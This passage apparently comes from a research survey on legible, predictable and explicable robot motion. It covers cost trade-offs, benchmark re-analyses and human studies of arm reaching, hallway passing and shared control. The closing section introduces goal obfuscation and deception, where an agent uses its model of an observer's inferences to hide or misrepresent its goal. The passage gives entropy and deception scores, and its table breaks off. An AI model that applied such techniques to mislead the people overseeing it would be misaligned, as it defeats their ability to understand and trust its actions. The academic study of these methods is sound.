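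This doesn't remove M^0, since the robot may still be broken, and a detour much longer than any sensible signal would still look odd. It also makes the task harder for the observer, who must now reason about an agent that reasons about them. Miura and Zilberstein point out that an observer who suspects the robot might mislead them may even draw the opposite conclusion from its movements. An observer who expects a signal also learns from its absence. If a robot bound for B takes the corridor, perhaps because it is in a hurry, this observer's belief in B is now 0.28, compared with 0.44 for an observer who expected no signal.

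## What the three properties cost in task performance

On the grid with three goals, clear behaviour took the robot no extra time or effort. More often, the clear or expected behaviour takes more time or effort than the most efficient one, and a designer has to decide how much extra to accept. A planner can apply that decision by minimising a weighted sum, keeping the time or effort under a cap, or following a strict order of priorities.

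### Weights, caps and priorities

For explicable planning, Zhang and colleagues minimized the robot's cost plus α times the plan's distance from the expected plan. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the problem has two objectives, which they add together to keep planning simple. If α is positive, any plan that does better than the chosen one on one objective must do worse on the other.

The sum also limits the extra cost. The robot's plan adds at most α to the cost for each unit by which it reduces the distance, so with a distance between 0 and 1, the plan costs at most α more than the cheapest one. With the exponential cost difference, there is no such limit because that measure has no maximum.

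A planner that minimises cost plus α times distance from the expected plan can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans have costs of 6, 8 and 10 and distances of 4, 3 and 0. The middle plan beats the first only if α is above 2, and beats the last only if α is below about 0.67, so no value of α selects it. A planner that minimises distance with a cost cap of 9 would choose the middle plan.

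A cap, such as Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region, limits the worst case in the units of the task. But the planner isn't penalized for any cost below the cap, so it may go right up to the cap for a negligible gain. The cap also has to apply to the robot's own cost. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) instead sets a limit in the observer's model, treating all plans below a certain multiple of the lowest cost as ones the observer might expect. That limit doesn't bound what such a plan would cost the robot.

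With a strict order of priorities, the planner first finds the best value for one objective and then uses the next objective to choose among the plans that achieve it. On the grid, putting cost first and legibility second would make the robot begin by moving left. The method fails when a single option is best on the top objective, because the other objectives then have no influence (*Multi-objective optimization*, 2022). Putting legibility first can be worse. In Dragan and Srinivasa's two-object scene, legibility has no maximum, so the planner would never finish the first stage.

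A strict order of objectives avoids the need to convert one unit into another. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026) uses one to put continuity of care ahead of overtime without deciding how many hours of overtime continuity is worth. However, the usual method solves a separate problem for each objective and adds every earlier optimum as a constraint, which *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes as computationally demanding. A single combined score can reproduce the order when the objectives take whole-number values, but according to *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), no such score exists when they vary continuously, as the length of an arm's path does.

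*Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) uses a less rigid version, which lets the top objective fall short of its best value by a set factor so that lower-priority objectives can improve. When the top objective is task cost, this caps the cost at a set percentage of the lowest possible cost.

The table shows these methods applied to the two-route example with its original costs and the long loop. The corridor has a cost of 6 and leaves the observer with a belief of 0.47 in B. The side passage has a cost of 8 and gives a belief of 0.98, and the loop has a cost of 20 and gives 0.99995.

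| Method | Chooses the corridor | Chooses the side passage | Chooses the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight w on the belief in B | w below 3.9 | w from 3.9 to about 590 | w above about 590 |
| Cap on cost | 6 to just under 8 | 8 to just under 20 | 20 or more |
| Cost first, no slack | always | never | never |
| Cost first, with slack | less than 33% | 33% to just under 233% | 233% or more |
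| Legibility first | never | never | always |

The weighted sum does well here because the loop adds little to the belief. With a cap of 20, the robot would take the loop, adding 12 units of cost to raise the belief by 0.02. Combining a cap with a small weight on cost avoids this.

### Legible plans from a standard planner

Persiani and Hellström measured what legibility costs in nine planning domains. They use a weighted sum and an unmodified planner:

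1. The planner generates k different plans for the true goal in M^R. Each time it finds a plan, it forbids that plan and searches again.
2. A translation step converts the plans and the candidate goals into the observer's model.
3. A goal recogniser calculates the observer's belief after every prefix of every plan, and the algorithm averages the resulting legibility scores.
4. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of γ for each action and returns the plan with the highest total.

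The planner has to generate whole plans because the next action can make the previous ones unclear. The result is only the best of the k candidates, so a more legible plan may exist outside the set.

The recogniser turns the cost ratio R, introduced with inverse planning, into probabilities proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ controls how sharply the observer discriminates. In the two-route example, the side passage gives R = 6/8 for B and 6/12 for A. With τ = 0.1, the belief in B is 0.92. The long loop gives R = 6/20 for B and 6/30 for A, so the belief in B is only 0.73. This observer therefore learns less from the loop than from the side passage, whereas the loop scores higher under Dragan and Srinivasa's formula.

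Persiani and Hellström illustrate the method with a scout robot in a building full of toxic gas. The commander outside believes the floor is clear and any room could be the destination. The most legible route keeps away from the other rooms but crosses obstacles that only the robot knows about. The algorithm calculates a route's legibility from the commander's map and its cost from the robot's.

### The benchmark

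For each domain, Persiani and Hellström drew ten problems from a public collection and picked the true goal at random from four candidates. The table gives the results for 200 plans per problem and an observer who sees every action. Legibility and length are expressed as multiples of the optimal plan's values.

| Domain | Actions in the optimal plan | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
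|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 31.3 | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 15.3 | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 28.3 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 10.6 | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 16.6 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 4.9 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Lifts (miconic) | 24.9 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 17.2 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
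| Intrusion detection | 17.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How much legibility a longer plan adds varies greatly by domain. On the campus, plans 10% longer than optimal were 32% more legible, while on the grid, plans 35% longer were barely more legible. In intrusion detection, no candidate was noticeably more legible than the optimal plan.

The legibility score uses cross-entropy, which measures how far the recogniser's beliefs are from certainty about the true goal, so a score of 3.08 does not mean that the observer's belief in that goal was three times as high. Persiani and Hellström do not explain how they turn cross-entropy into a score that rises with legibility.

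The published legibility figures under a penalty are also probably too low. With γ = 0.001, the blocks-world plans were still 6.24 times as long as the optimal ones, but their legibility figure fell from 2.44 to 1.87. A penalty can only make the algorithm switch to shorter plans, so if the lengths stayed the same, the plans did too, and their legibility should not have changed. The published figures most likely already have the penalty subtracted. The plan lengths are not affected by this problem. A penalty of 0.01 removed most of the extra actions in logistics but left blocks-world plans at two and a half times the optimal length.

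The same increase in plan length improves legibility less when the observer misses some of what the agent does. When the simulated observer missed 80% of the actions and their details, the unpenalised logistics plans were still 44% longer than the optimal ones but only 1.15 times as legible.

### Why the plans went round in circles

Persiani and Hellström attribute the extreme lengths in logistics and blocks-world to loops of actions that keep raising the legibility score. They do not explain why loops raise the score, but their formulas contain two possible causes.

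The ratio R can raise the belief in the true goal even when the robot makes no progress. Suppose the true goal takes 12 actions and another goal takes 6. If the robot wastes six actions and returns to where it started, R is 12/18 for the true goal and 6/12 for the other. With τ = 0.1 and equal priors, the belief in the true goal rises from 0.50 to 0.84. In the plain formula for noisy rationality, the wasted cost would be the same for both goals and cancel out.

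Extra steps taken once the goal is fairly clear also raise the average, because the benchmark gave them the same weight as the unclear steps at the beginning. If the belief is 0.5 for four steps and 0.9 for the next four, the average is 0.70. Eight more steps at 0.9 would raise it to 0.80. The definition allows the early steps to have more weight, which would reduce this effect.

Generating more candidates made the problem worse. Without a penalty, increasing the number of plans from 50 to 200 raised the average legibility figure across the domains from 1.31 to 1.54, but it also raised the average plan length from 1.36 to 2.09 times the optimum. A larger set contains more long plans that score well.

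The same recogniser program that selected these plans also judged all of them, with no human judges. Its four candidate goals always included the true one, and it had no hypothesis that the robot's model was unknown. A person who watched a robot stack and unstack blocks for about 95 actions, when 15 would do, might well conclude that it was broken. Persiani and Hellström leave human judgements to future work.

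### When the expected behaviour is dangerous

An agent that follows expectations can also be unsafe, as well as slower. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot arm that hands a box to a person. The person expects the robot to put the box down close by, next to a cup. If the cup is empty, knocking it over does no harm. If it is full, the spilled water could cause an electric shock, so the robot should put the box further away. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full, so M_h^R is the same in both cases, and the expected behaviour is dangerous when the cup is full.

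A weighted sum accounts for the danger only through the robot's cost. Suppose the scraping robot's arm could jam in the corridor, which raises the corridor's expected cost from 9 to 30. If surprise is the extra cost the observer sees, the totals are 30 for the corridor and 8 + 2α for the side passage, so the robot still takes the corridor when α is above 11. Hanni and colleagues object that the designer sets α without limiting how much the robot may lose in its own model.

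They therefore make the task a constraint. Among the permitted policies, the robot looks for those with the highest expected return in M_h^R, on the assumption that people expect whatever works best in their own model. A policy is permitted if its return in M^R satisfies

return of the policy from s ≥ δ × best possible return from s

for every state s. The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the robot has to be optimal, and at δ = 0.9 it may give up a tenth of its return. Because the condition covers the whole future from each state, small losses cannot add up beyond the bound, as they can under Miura and Zilberstein's limit on each step.

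Usually several policies qualify as best, since one may do better in M_h^R from one state and another from a different state. Hanni and colleagues call these the Pareto set. A permitted policy is in the set if every permitted policy that does better from some state does worse from another. Standard methods for constrained decision processes rely on a single model of how actions work, so they don't apply when the objective is defined in M_h^R and the constraint in M^R.

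The exact search first removes every action that would break the bound even if the robot behaved optimally afterwards. It then starts from the robot's optimal policy and replaces one action at a time with another that is no better for the robot, abandoning a branch as soon as the return breaks the bound in any state. A faster, greedy search also starts from the optimal policy, but it only makes changes that improve the return in M_h^R, and it stops at a single policy from the Pareto set.

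### What the bound achieved

In a small simulated world, an agent has to walk along a cliff to reach a goal. It can walk safely on the edge, but an observer thinks it might slip and expects it to stay well away. With δ = 0.90, the exact search examined about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes on a laptop and found three that qualified, while the greedy search examined 19 in about a second. In a larger version, with δ = 0.95, the agent kept some distance from the edge, but less than the observer expected.

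In a second world, an agent collects coins in a cave while a monster pursues it. The agent's own best policy takes both coins and stays close to the monster, but the observer expects it to keep away and take only one. With δ = 0.90, the policy that Hanni and colleagues selected took both coins by a longer path and stayed farther from the monster. The Pareto set contained 197 policies.

In both worlds the observer was more cautious than the agent, so the bound limited lost efficiency and did not prevent harm. The third test, which was closer to the original worry, used a physical robot that had to bring a napkin to a person at a table, where a vase of water restricted its arm. Hanni and colleagues assumed the person would expect the napkin beside the plate, but reaching there directly risked tipping the vase. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove its base round to the person's side and put the napkin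 by the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase first. Both policies met the person's expectation without the risk, but took more effort than leaving the napkin by the vase. The researchers calculated explicability from the assumed model and did not collect ratings from people.

The method equates danger with a low expected return, which can hide rare accidents. Suppose one policy is safe and always gets a return of 100, while another gets 100 in 98% of runs but falls off the cliff in the other 2%, for a return of −100. The second policy's expected return is 96, so a bound of 0.95 permits it. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest that future work account for variability in behaviour. A separate limit on the probability of an accident would address the problem more directly.

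### Choosing the weight or the bound

A cap or bound is easier to choose than a weight because a designer can often derive it from the task. A delivery robot may have ten minutes to spare, or enough battery for a route 20% longer than the shortest. In the cliff example, the best return is 94 and the longest safe detour returns 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest a bound of 90/94 = 0.957. Unsafe behaviour has a far lower return, so this bound permits every reasonable detour and excludes falling off the cliff.

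That figure depends on how the designer set the rewards. If reaching the goal earned 1,000 instead of 100, the two returns would be 994 and 990, and a bound of 0.957 would let the agent give up about 43 units of return instead of 4. The ratio also fails when returns are negative, as in a task with only penalties. If the best possible return is −10, a δ of 0.9 requires at least −9, which no policy can achieve. Limiting the absolute loss in return instead of the ratio avoids both problems.

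Weights carry over badly from one task to another. With a penalty of 0.01, Persiani and Hellström's logistics plans were 17% longer than necessary and their blocks-world plans 154% longer. At 0.1, the plans in every domain were nearly optimal but hardly more legible. A designer who uses a weight therefore has to try several values on the actual task and inspect the resulting plans. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* offers a way to find the ends of the range of trade-offs by solving the problem once with each objective given priority and comparing the results. In the two-route example, this gives a cost of 6 with a belief of 0.47 at one end and a cost of 20 with a belief of 0.99995 at the other.

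Many policies may satisfy a bound. Hanni and colleagues propose choosing among them by asking users which they prefer or by applying a further score. At the cliff, they chose the path with the fewest turns, and in the cave, the path with the greatest average distance from the monster.

Every bound relies on the robot's model, M^R, being right about the danger. The delivery robot that stacked a cup on top of an electronic device was following the best plan in its model, so it would have satisfied any bound on its return. The people who rated it knew about a risk that its model left out. When the observer's and robot's models differ, a designer therefore needs to check which is wrong before enforcing a bound.

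For legibility, one can derive the weight from what a wrong guess costs. Suppose a person prepares for one of the two goals, guesses in proportion to their belief, and wastes w units of effort if the guess is wrong. The expected total is then

cost of the route + w × (1 − belief in B)

which ranks the routes exactly as the weighted sum does. The side passage is worth its 2 extra units if a wrong guess costs more than 3.9. To use this, a designer has to know what the person does with the information, how early they need it and how costly their mistakes are. For explicability, the corresponding figure would be the cost of a surprised person stopping the robot or stepping in, but the studies of explicable plans recorded ratings and not interventions.

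## Whether people benefit: viewpoint, attention and shared tasks

Most experiments so far put the observer in front of a screen, with a clear view and nothing else to do. People who share a room with a robot see it from one side, look away and have their own work to do. A movement that scores well in a model may not help them, or may help in ways that their guesses about the robot's goal don't measure.

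### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. To start early, participants had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each participant completed four orders with each of three kinds of motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without a collision. Its planner built paths from random samples, so the arm could twist and turn. Predictable motion, in the 2013 sense, was the most efficient reach, and legible motion maximised the legibility score. The third order mattered most, because the two remaining cups stood close together and the participant didn't know which one came next.

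Two design choices affect the comparison. All movements lasted equally long, so the legible reach took no longer despite its longer path. The researchers also picked the least legible path from a small set of functional ones, so the results reflect a bad case of functional motion rather than a typical one.

Coordination time ran from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredient. It was 33% shorter with legible than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion. In the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

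Much of the gain disappeared before the order was complete, and total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). Video showed that some people identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Still, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The published test has 51 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated the 54 trials as coming from 54 different people. Such a test can miss a small gain that nearly everybody shares, so the evidence for a shorter total time is probably stronger than the p-value implies.

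In a direct choice, participants favoured the legible motion over the predictable one (p < 0.01), and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall. On the scales for fluency, trust, comfort and similar qualities, legible and predictable motion both scored well above functional motion but did not differ significantly from each other.

Participants also rated how well each reach had matched their expectations and how surprising it was. They tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable, although the predictable reach should have done better on these questions. Their ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91. Some described the predictable reach as inefficient, or misremembered it as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people rationalised, mistaking the motion that was easiest to work with for the one they would have expected.

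A follow-up with 16 people online supports this explanation. They had no cup to identify and thought about the motion they expected before they watched the videos. About 70% of their choices favoured the predictable reach (p = 0.025). That p-value fits 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice and the test probably treated the two choices as independent. This makes the result somewhat less certain. The follow-up also adds to the doubts about the explicability studies in which raters judged a plan only after seeing it.

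Unexpectedly, several participants saw a purpose in the functional motion's random turns. They said the robot was searching, had its own agenda or had tricked them. These people looked for an intention behind the odd behaviour, whereas the unknown-model hypothesis treats such behaviour as noise. They mainly complained that they couldn't coordinate with the robot, and few seemed to feel unsafe.

### When a straight reach is as clear

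Other experiments give less support to exaggeration. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of generating arm movements and found that which worked best depended on the arm's design and how success was measured. According to a summary in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018), simple, straight movements could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

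The number of possible targets matters too. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues placed 15 coloured cups in a row in front of Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Thirty people each watched 150 live reaches, each lasting eight seconds, towards ten of the cups and turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. Their reaction time was the moment the pointer entered the target zone for the last time, so a wrong guess added only the time by which it delayed the right one.

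People were fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup throughout. They were second fastest when a pointing hand followed an exaggerated curve, although this difference was not significant in any published comparison. When the hand moved in a straight line but pointed down at the table, people were significantly slower than when it pointed at the cup. Where the hand pointed therefore seems to have mattered more than the shape of its path.

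A curve helps little when there are cups on both sides of the target, as with the middle goal in a row of three. But Zhao and colleagues designed their curves by hand and did not optimise them with the legibility score, so a better curve might have beaten the other movements. The slowest movement was the one that changed the robot's joint angles least. It didn't look efficient, although it was efficient for the robot, and it stayed slower than the others even with practice over three rounds.

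Kebüde and colleagues asked whether people exaggerate their movements when they want to be understood. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat opposite and worked on a laptop. In the other, the experimenter watched, and participants had to use only the reaching movement, not gaze or pointing, to show which bottle they wanted.

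When participants tried to communicate, their movements took longer, 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. They also opened their hand fully at 59% of the movement instead of 71%, though nobody reported doing this on purpose. In 103 of 224 comparisons they changed their grip, for instance taking the farther bottle from the top and the nearer one from the side. Large sideways swings were rare and occurred mainly when one bottle partly blocked the other. The video recordings could not show deviations of a centimetre or two, so people may have exaggerated slightly. In the pilot, participants who already knew the research on legible motion exaggerated most.

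Kebüde and colleagues then showed 30 people videos of a simulated arm using these cues, alone and in every combination. A correct guess scored the fraction of the video that had played by then, and a wrong guess scored 1, so lower scores are better.

| Cues in the movement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Changed grip | 0.515 |
| Longer duration | 0.504 |
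| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.493 |
| Longer duration and changed grip | 0.460 |
| All cues, including the early opening of the hand | 0.444 |

Exaggeration made guesses worse unless the robot also changed its grip. The best combination of cues included exaggeration, but exaggeration added little to what the other cues had achieved. The benefit of a longer duration is uncertain because a correct guess after the same number of seconds scores better in a longer video.

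Kebüde and colleagues suspect that exaggeration failed partly because of the camera view. Viewers saw the arm from across the table on a flat screen, which made depth hard to judge, and the path always swung horizontally away from the other object.

### What the observer can see

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, had already built the viewpoint into the planner. The legibility formula assumes an observer who knows exactly where the robot is in three dimensions. Their method first projects every waypoint of the path, and every goal, onto the flat image that the observer sees. It then calculates the cost of the projected path:

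C_view[trajectory] = C[projection of the trajectory]

The rest of the method is unchanged, but the best movement can be very different. Suppose two bottles stand next to each other from the robot's point of view, but the observer sits at the side and sees one behind the other. A swing to the right now moves the hand along the observer's line of sight and is barely visible. The farther bottle appears higher in the observer's image, so a robot reaching for it should raise its hand.

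The earlier example, with two objects two units apart, shows how much viewpoint matters. When the hand moved one unit towards the target's side, an observer directly above had a belief of 0.88 in the target. For an observer at the side, looking down at an angle of 9 degrees, the same movement gives a belief of 0.51 if we ignore perspective. Raising the hand by one unit gives 0.58, which is still weak evidence because the two objects almost coincide in this observer's image.

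Objects can also hide part of the movement. While the robot is out of sight, changing its path has no effect on the observer's belief, so the optimiser plans an almost straight path through the hidden part and exaggerates the movement only where the observer can see it. The point where the robot reappears still affects the observer's belief.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both ideas with videos of a dot moving along paths of equal cost and duration. Participants named the dot's goal at three moments and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Wrong answers scored zero, and earlier answers counted for more. Scores were higher when the path took account of a hidden area (94 responses, p = 0.01) and when it took account of a side view (196 responses, p = 0.04). But in the side view, scores fell towards the end. The dot had risen to indicate the farther goal, and when it came back down, some viewers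 thought it had changed its mind.

With a simulated robot arm, the share of correct guesses rose from 20% for the original legible movement to 44% for the improved one. Random guessing between the two bottles would be right half the time, so the original movement misled most viewers and the improved one only brought their accuracy close to chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that arm movement alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest that the robot also move its head and torso.

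### Passing in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor can easily see which end it is heading for, but needs to know on which side it will pass. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) therefore compared robots that conveyed a destination with robots that conveyed a passing side.

All their robots used model predictive control, which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the beginning and plans again. Twenty times a second, the controller compared 250 possible paths for the next three seconds. It assumed that the person would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Each path received a cost

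J = a_F × functional cost + a_L × legibility cost

where the functional cost covers safety, efficiency and obstacles. The legibility cost is minus the observer's belief in the intended goal or side, with more weight on the early steps. The belief comes from a version of noisy rationality:

P(intent | motion) ∝ exp(−cost for that intent / λ)

The parameter λ is meant to represent inattention. It works like 1/β, so a higher value makes the observer's belief vaguer. In the two-route example, the side passage gives a belief in B of 0.98 at λ = 1, 0.73 at λ = 4 and 0.60 at λ = 10. This is only a rough description of distraction, since a person who looks at a phone misses part of the movement entirely and may interpret the rest quite well. The studies did not vary λ, so they don't test whether it describes distracted people correctly.

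The five controllers differed in what they conveyed:

- The destination controller signalled which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side controller signalled left or right, chosen at random before the encounter.
- The adaptive-side controller predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- Social Momentum, an earlier method, used the angular momentum of the robot and the person around each other. Its sign shows on which side they are passing, and the controller rewarded movements that reinforced it.
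- The plain controller left out the legibility cost.

The destination controller's predictable and legible paths are the same, because driving efficiently towards one end already rules out the other. The controller therefore gives the pedestrian no new information.

In the first study, 45 people walked back and forth in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, placing stickers at either end as if inspecting a factory. On each crossing, they met a wheeled robot head-on. Each person encountered all five controllers. The ratings in the table are on 9-point scales. "Conflict resolved" is how many seconds before their closest approach the person and robot settled on courses that would take them past each other at least 0.8 metres apart.

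| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict resolved (s) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Plain | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

People walked more smoothly, with lower average acceleration, when the robot used any of the three methods of signalling a side than when it used the plain or destination controller. They rated Social Momentum and the adaptive controller as more competent than the other three, and found the destination controller more mentally and physically demanding than those two. Ratings of effort, which was a separate question, did not differ significantly between controllers, and neither did the amount of unnecessary turning in people's paths.

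Answers to the one question that asked about legibility directly, whether people could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go, did not differ between controllers either. The wording may explain this, because "where" in a hallway suggests the destination, which was obvious with every controller.

After the experiment, Goyal and colleagues therefore added the last two measures in the table as behavioural signs of legibility. But a robot can resolve a conflict early by getting out of the way, whether or not the person understands its intention. Social Momentum made the earliest and widest swerves and also did the largest share of the avoidance.

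The fixed-side controller is a better test of the two explanations because it chose its side regardless of the person. It resolved conflicts earlier than the plain controller and made people walk more smoothly, even though it kept to the usual passing side in only 51% of encounters, compared with 76% for the plain one. So an early signal probably has some benefit by itself. But people rated the two controllers equally competent, and some complained that the fixed-side robot didn't adapt to them. They may have rated the adaptive controllers higher as much for adapting to them as for being clear.

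### Walking while distracted

In the second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. This study tested only Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the plain one. Goyal and colleagues reused the first study's results for comparison. The distracted people reported about twice the mental demand and walked more slowly, at 0.96 instead of 1.11 metres per second, so the distraction clearly worked.

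When people were distracted, their ratings no longer differed significantly between the controllers, but their movements still did. Average acceleration was lower with Social Momentum than with the plain controller (p < 0.05), and conflicts were resolved 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the plain controller. The adaptive controller was in between at 1.78 seconds, but its advantage in acceleration was not significant. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to a robot's movement without forming much of an opinion about it.

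The researchers expected legible motion to help more under distraction than without it, but found no evidence for this. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit of Social Momentum appeared larger for people who walked faster, but the overall test for that pattern was not significant.

The conflict measure may also not show how soon people understood the robot. If it did, distracted people should have resolved conflicts later than attentive people, but with all three controllers they resolved them about 0.5 to 0.7 seconds earlier. Slower walking would increase the time left when a conflict was resolved by only about 12%, far less than the actual increase. The robot accelerated more in the second study, so it may have made more of the adjustments when people paid less attention.

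The robot drove at only 0.33 metres per second, so collisions were easy to avoid, and it met one person at a time in a laboratory. *But where are you going* notes that most studies of robot motion took place in laboratories or public spaces, and that other factors may dominate in industrial workplaces.

### Sharing control of an arm

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what the person wants and helps. The method is mainly for people with motor impairments. The person knows the goal but can't tell whether the robot has understood it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses legible motion to show the user which goal the robot has inferred. The user can then let go of the joystick if the robot has guessed right, or correct it early if it hasn't.

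The user acts at every moment, so the robot can't plan a whole path in advance. It scores single actions instead:

legibility of an action = log [P(action | inferred goal) / P(action | most similar other goal)]

The probabilities come from a noisily rational model of the user. The robot scores each action by adding its closeness to the inferred goal to its legibility multiplied by a weight, then picks the action with the highest score. In the two-route example, suppose the robot has inferred goal B and uses the negative of each route's cost instead of closeness. The side passage has a legibility of 3.9 and the corridor −0.1, so the robot takes the side passage if the weight is above 0.5.

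Unlike a probability, this score keeps rising as the evidence grows. With the long loop added, a weight above 2 would make the robot choose it. Liu and colleagues avoid such extreme paths by considering only directions within a cone around the direct one, which works like a trust region.

The arm then blends the two commands:

movement = u × user's command + (1 − u) × robot's command

The user's share of control, u, starts at 0.6 and falls towards 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal. With a confidence of 0.8 and the distance halfway through its range, u is 0.5. If the user lets go, the robot takes over completely.

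In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two goals that lay in almost the same direction. The program stopped halfway, and they were asked what they thought the robot had understood.

| Weight on legibility | Said the robot understood them | Named the robot's inferred goal correctly | Intuitiveness (1–10) | Collaboration (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
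| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Participants found the strongest setting the most intuitive, but it did not improve collaboration further, and some found the robot too assertive. The high percentages may also overstate how well participants understood the robot. If it nearly always inferred the right goal, a participant who trusted it could name their own goal and be correct. Trials in which the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal would have shown whether participants were reading its motion.

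With a real arm and two boxes 8 cm apart, 15 people rated the legible version much higher for intuitiveness (8.25 versus 5.08) and collaboration (8.17 versus 5.28). The average strength of their joystick input fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds versus 9.9). Because they gave input for longer, their total effort per reach fell by only about 18%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confident mistakes. Legibility makes a robot's mistake easier to notice, but the blending can make it harder to correct. At u = 0.2, if the user pushes with full force in exactly the opposite direction, the arm still moves the wrong way at 60% of its speed until the robot revises its belief. At u = 0.6, the arm would move in the user's direction.

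### Where the measures disagree

The studies in which people acted rarely found an improvement on every measure.

| Comparison | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea orders: legible and predictable reach | Time to identify the cup, preference | Total task time, ratings of fluency and trust | |
| Hallway: Social Momentum and plain controller | Acceleration, competence | Effort, telling where the robot wants to go | |
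| Hallway with distraction: the same two | Acceleration, conflict resolution | Ratings of the robot | |
| Real arm: legible and ordinary assistance | Joystick input, ratings | | Task time |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the experiments were designed. Dragan and colleagues gave all reaches the same duration, which isolates the effect of the path but hides the extra time a longer path would normally take. Liu and colleagues let the duration vary and found that extra time. How surprising people say a movement is also depends on when researchers ask them. Before a movement, people can describe what they expect, but afterwards a movement that helped them may seem like the one they expected.

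Measures of guessing also differ in how they treat mistakes. Suppose people identify the goal after 30% of one movement but are right only 70% of the time, and after 50% of another movement but are right 95% of the time. On Kebüde and colleagues' score, where lower is better, the first movement is slightly better, at 0.51 against 0.53. If each wrong guess instead adds a loss of twice the movement's duration to the time taken to guess, the expected loss is 0.9 durations for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the second is clearly better.

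## Hiding intentions, and whether explicable behaviour deceives

In the experiments so far, the robot was meant to help the person watching it. But an agent that can predict what an observer will infer can also use that prediction to hide its goal or mislead the observer. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that observers cannot tell whether an agent is leading them to a true conclusion or a false one. A person who is 98% sure of a robot's goal feels equally sure whether the robot has informed or misled them.

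Hiding a goal can be legitimate. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) mentions military planning and the protection of private data, and gives the example of a cooking robot that keeps a company's secret ingredient from an onlooker.

### Obfuscation and deception

Obfuscation means keeping several goals plausible, so the observer can't settle on one. Deception means making a false goal more plausible than the true one. Both can also apply to plans. Chakraborti and colleagues describe goal obfuscation as the inverse of legibility. They describe plan obfuscation as the inverse of predictability, because an observer who knows the goal is still left with many possible plans.

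The Bayesian account has a score for each:

Deception = −P(true model | prefix)

Obfuscation = −Σ P(M | prefix) × log₂ P(M | prefix)

The second expression is the entropy of the observer's beliefs, measured in bits. It is zero if the observer is certain of one model and highest if all models seem equally likely. The table shows four possible states of belief about three goals.

| Observer's state | True goal | First false goal | Second false goal | Deception | Entropy (bits) |
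|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.57 |
| Undecided | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.58 |
| Undecided between false goals | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 1.37 |
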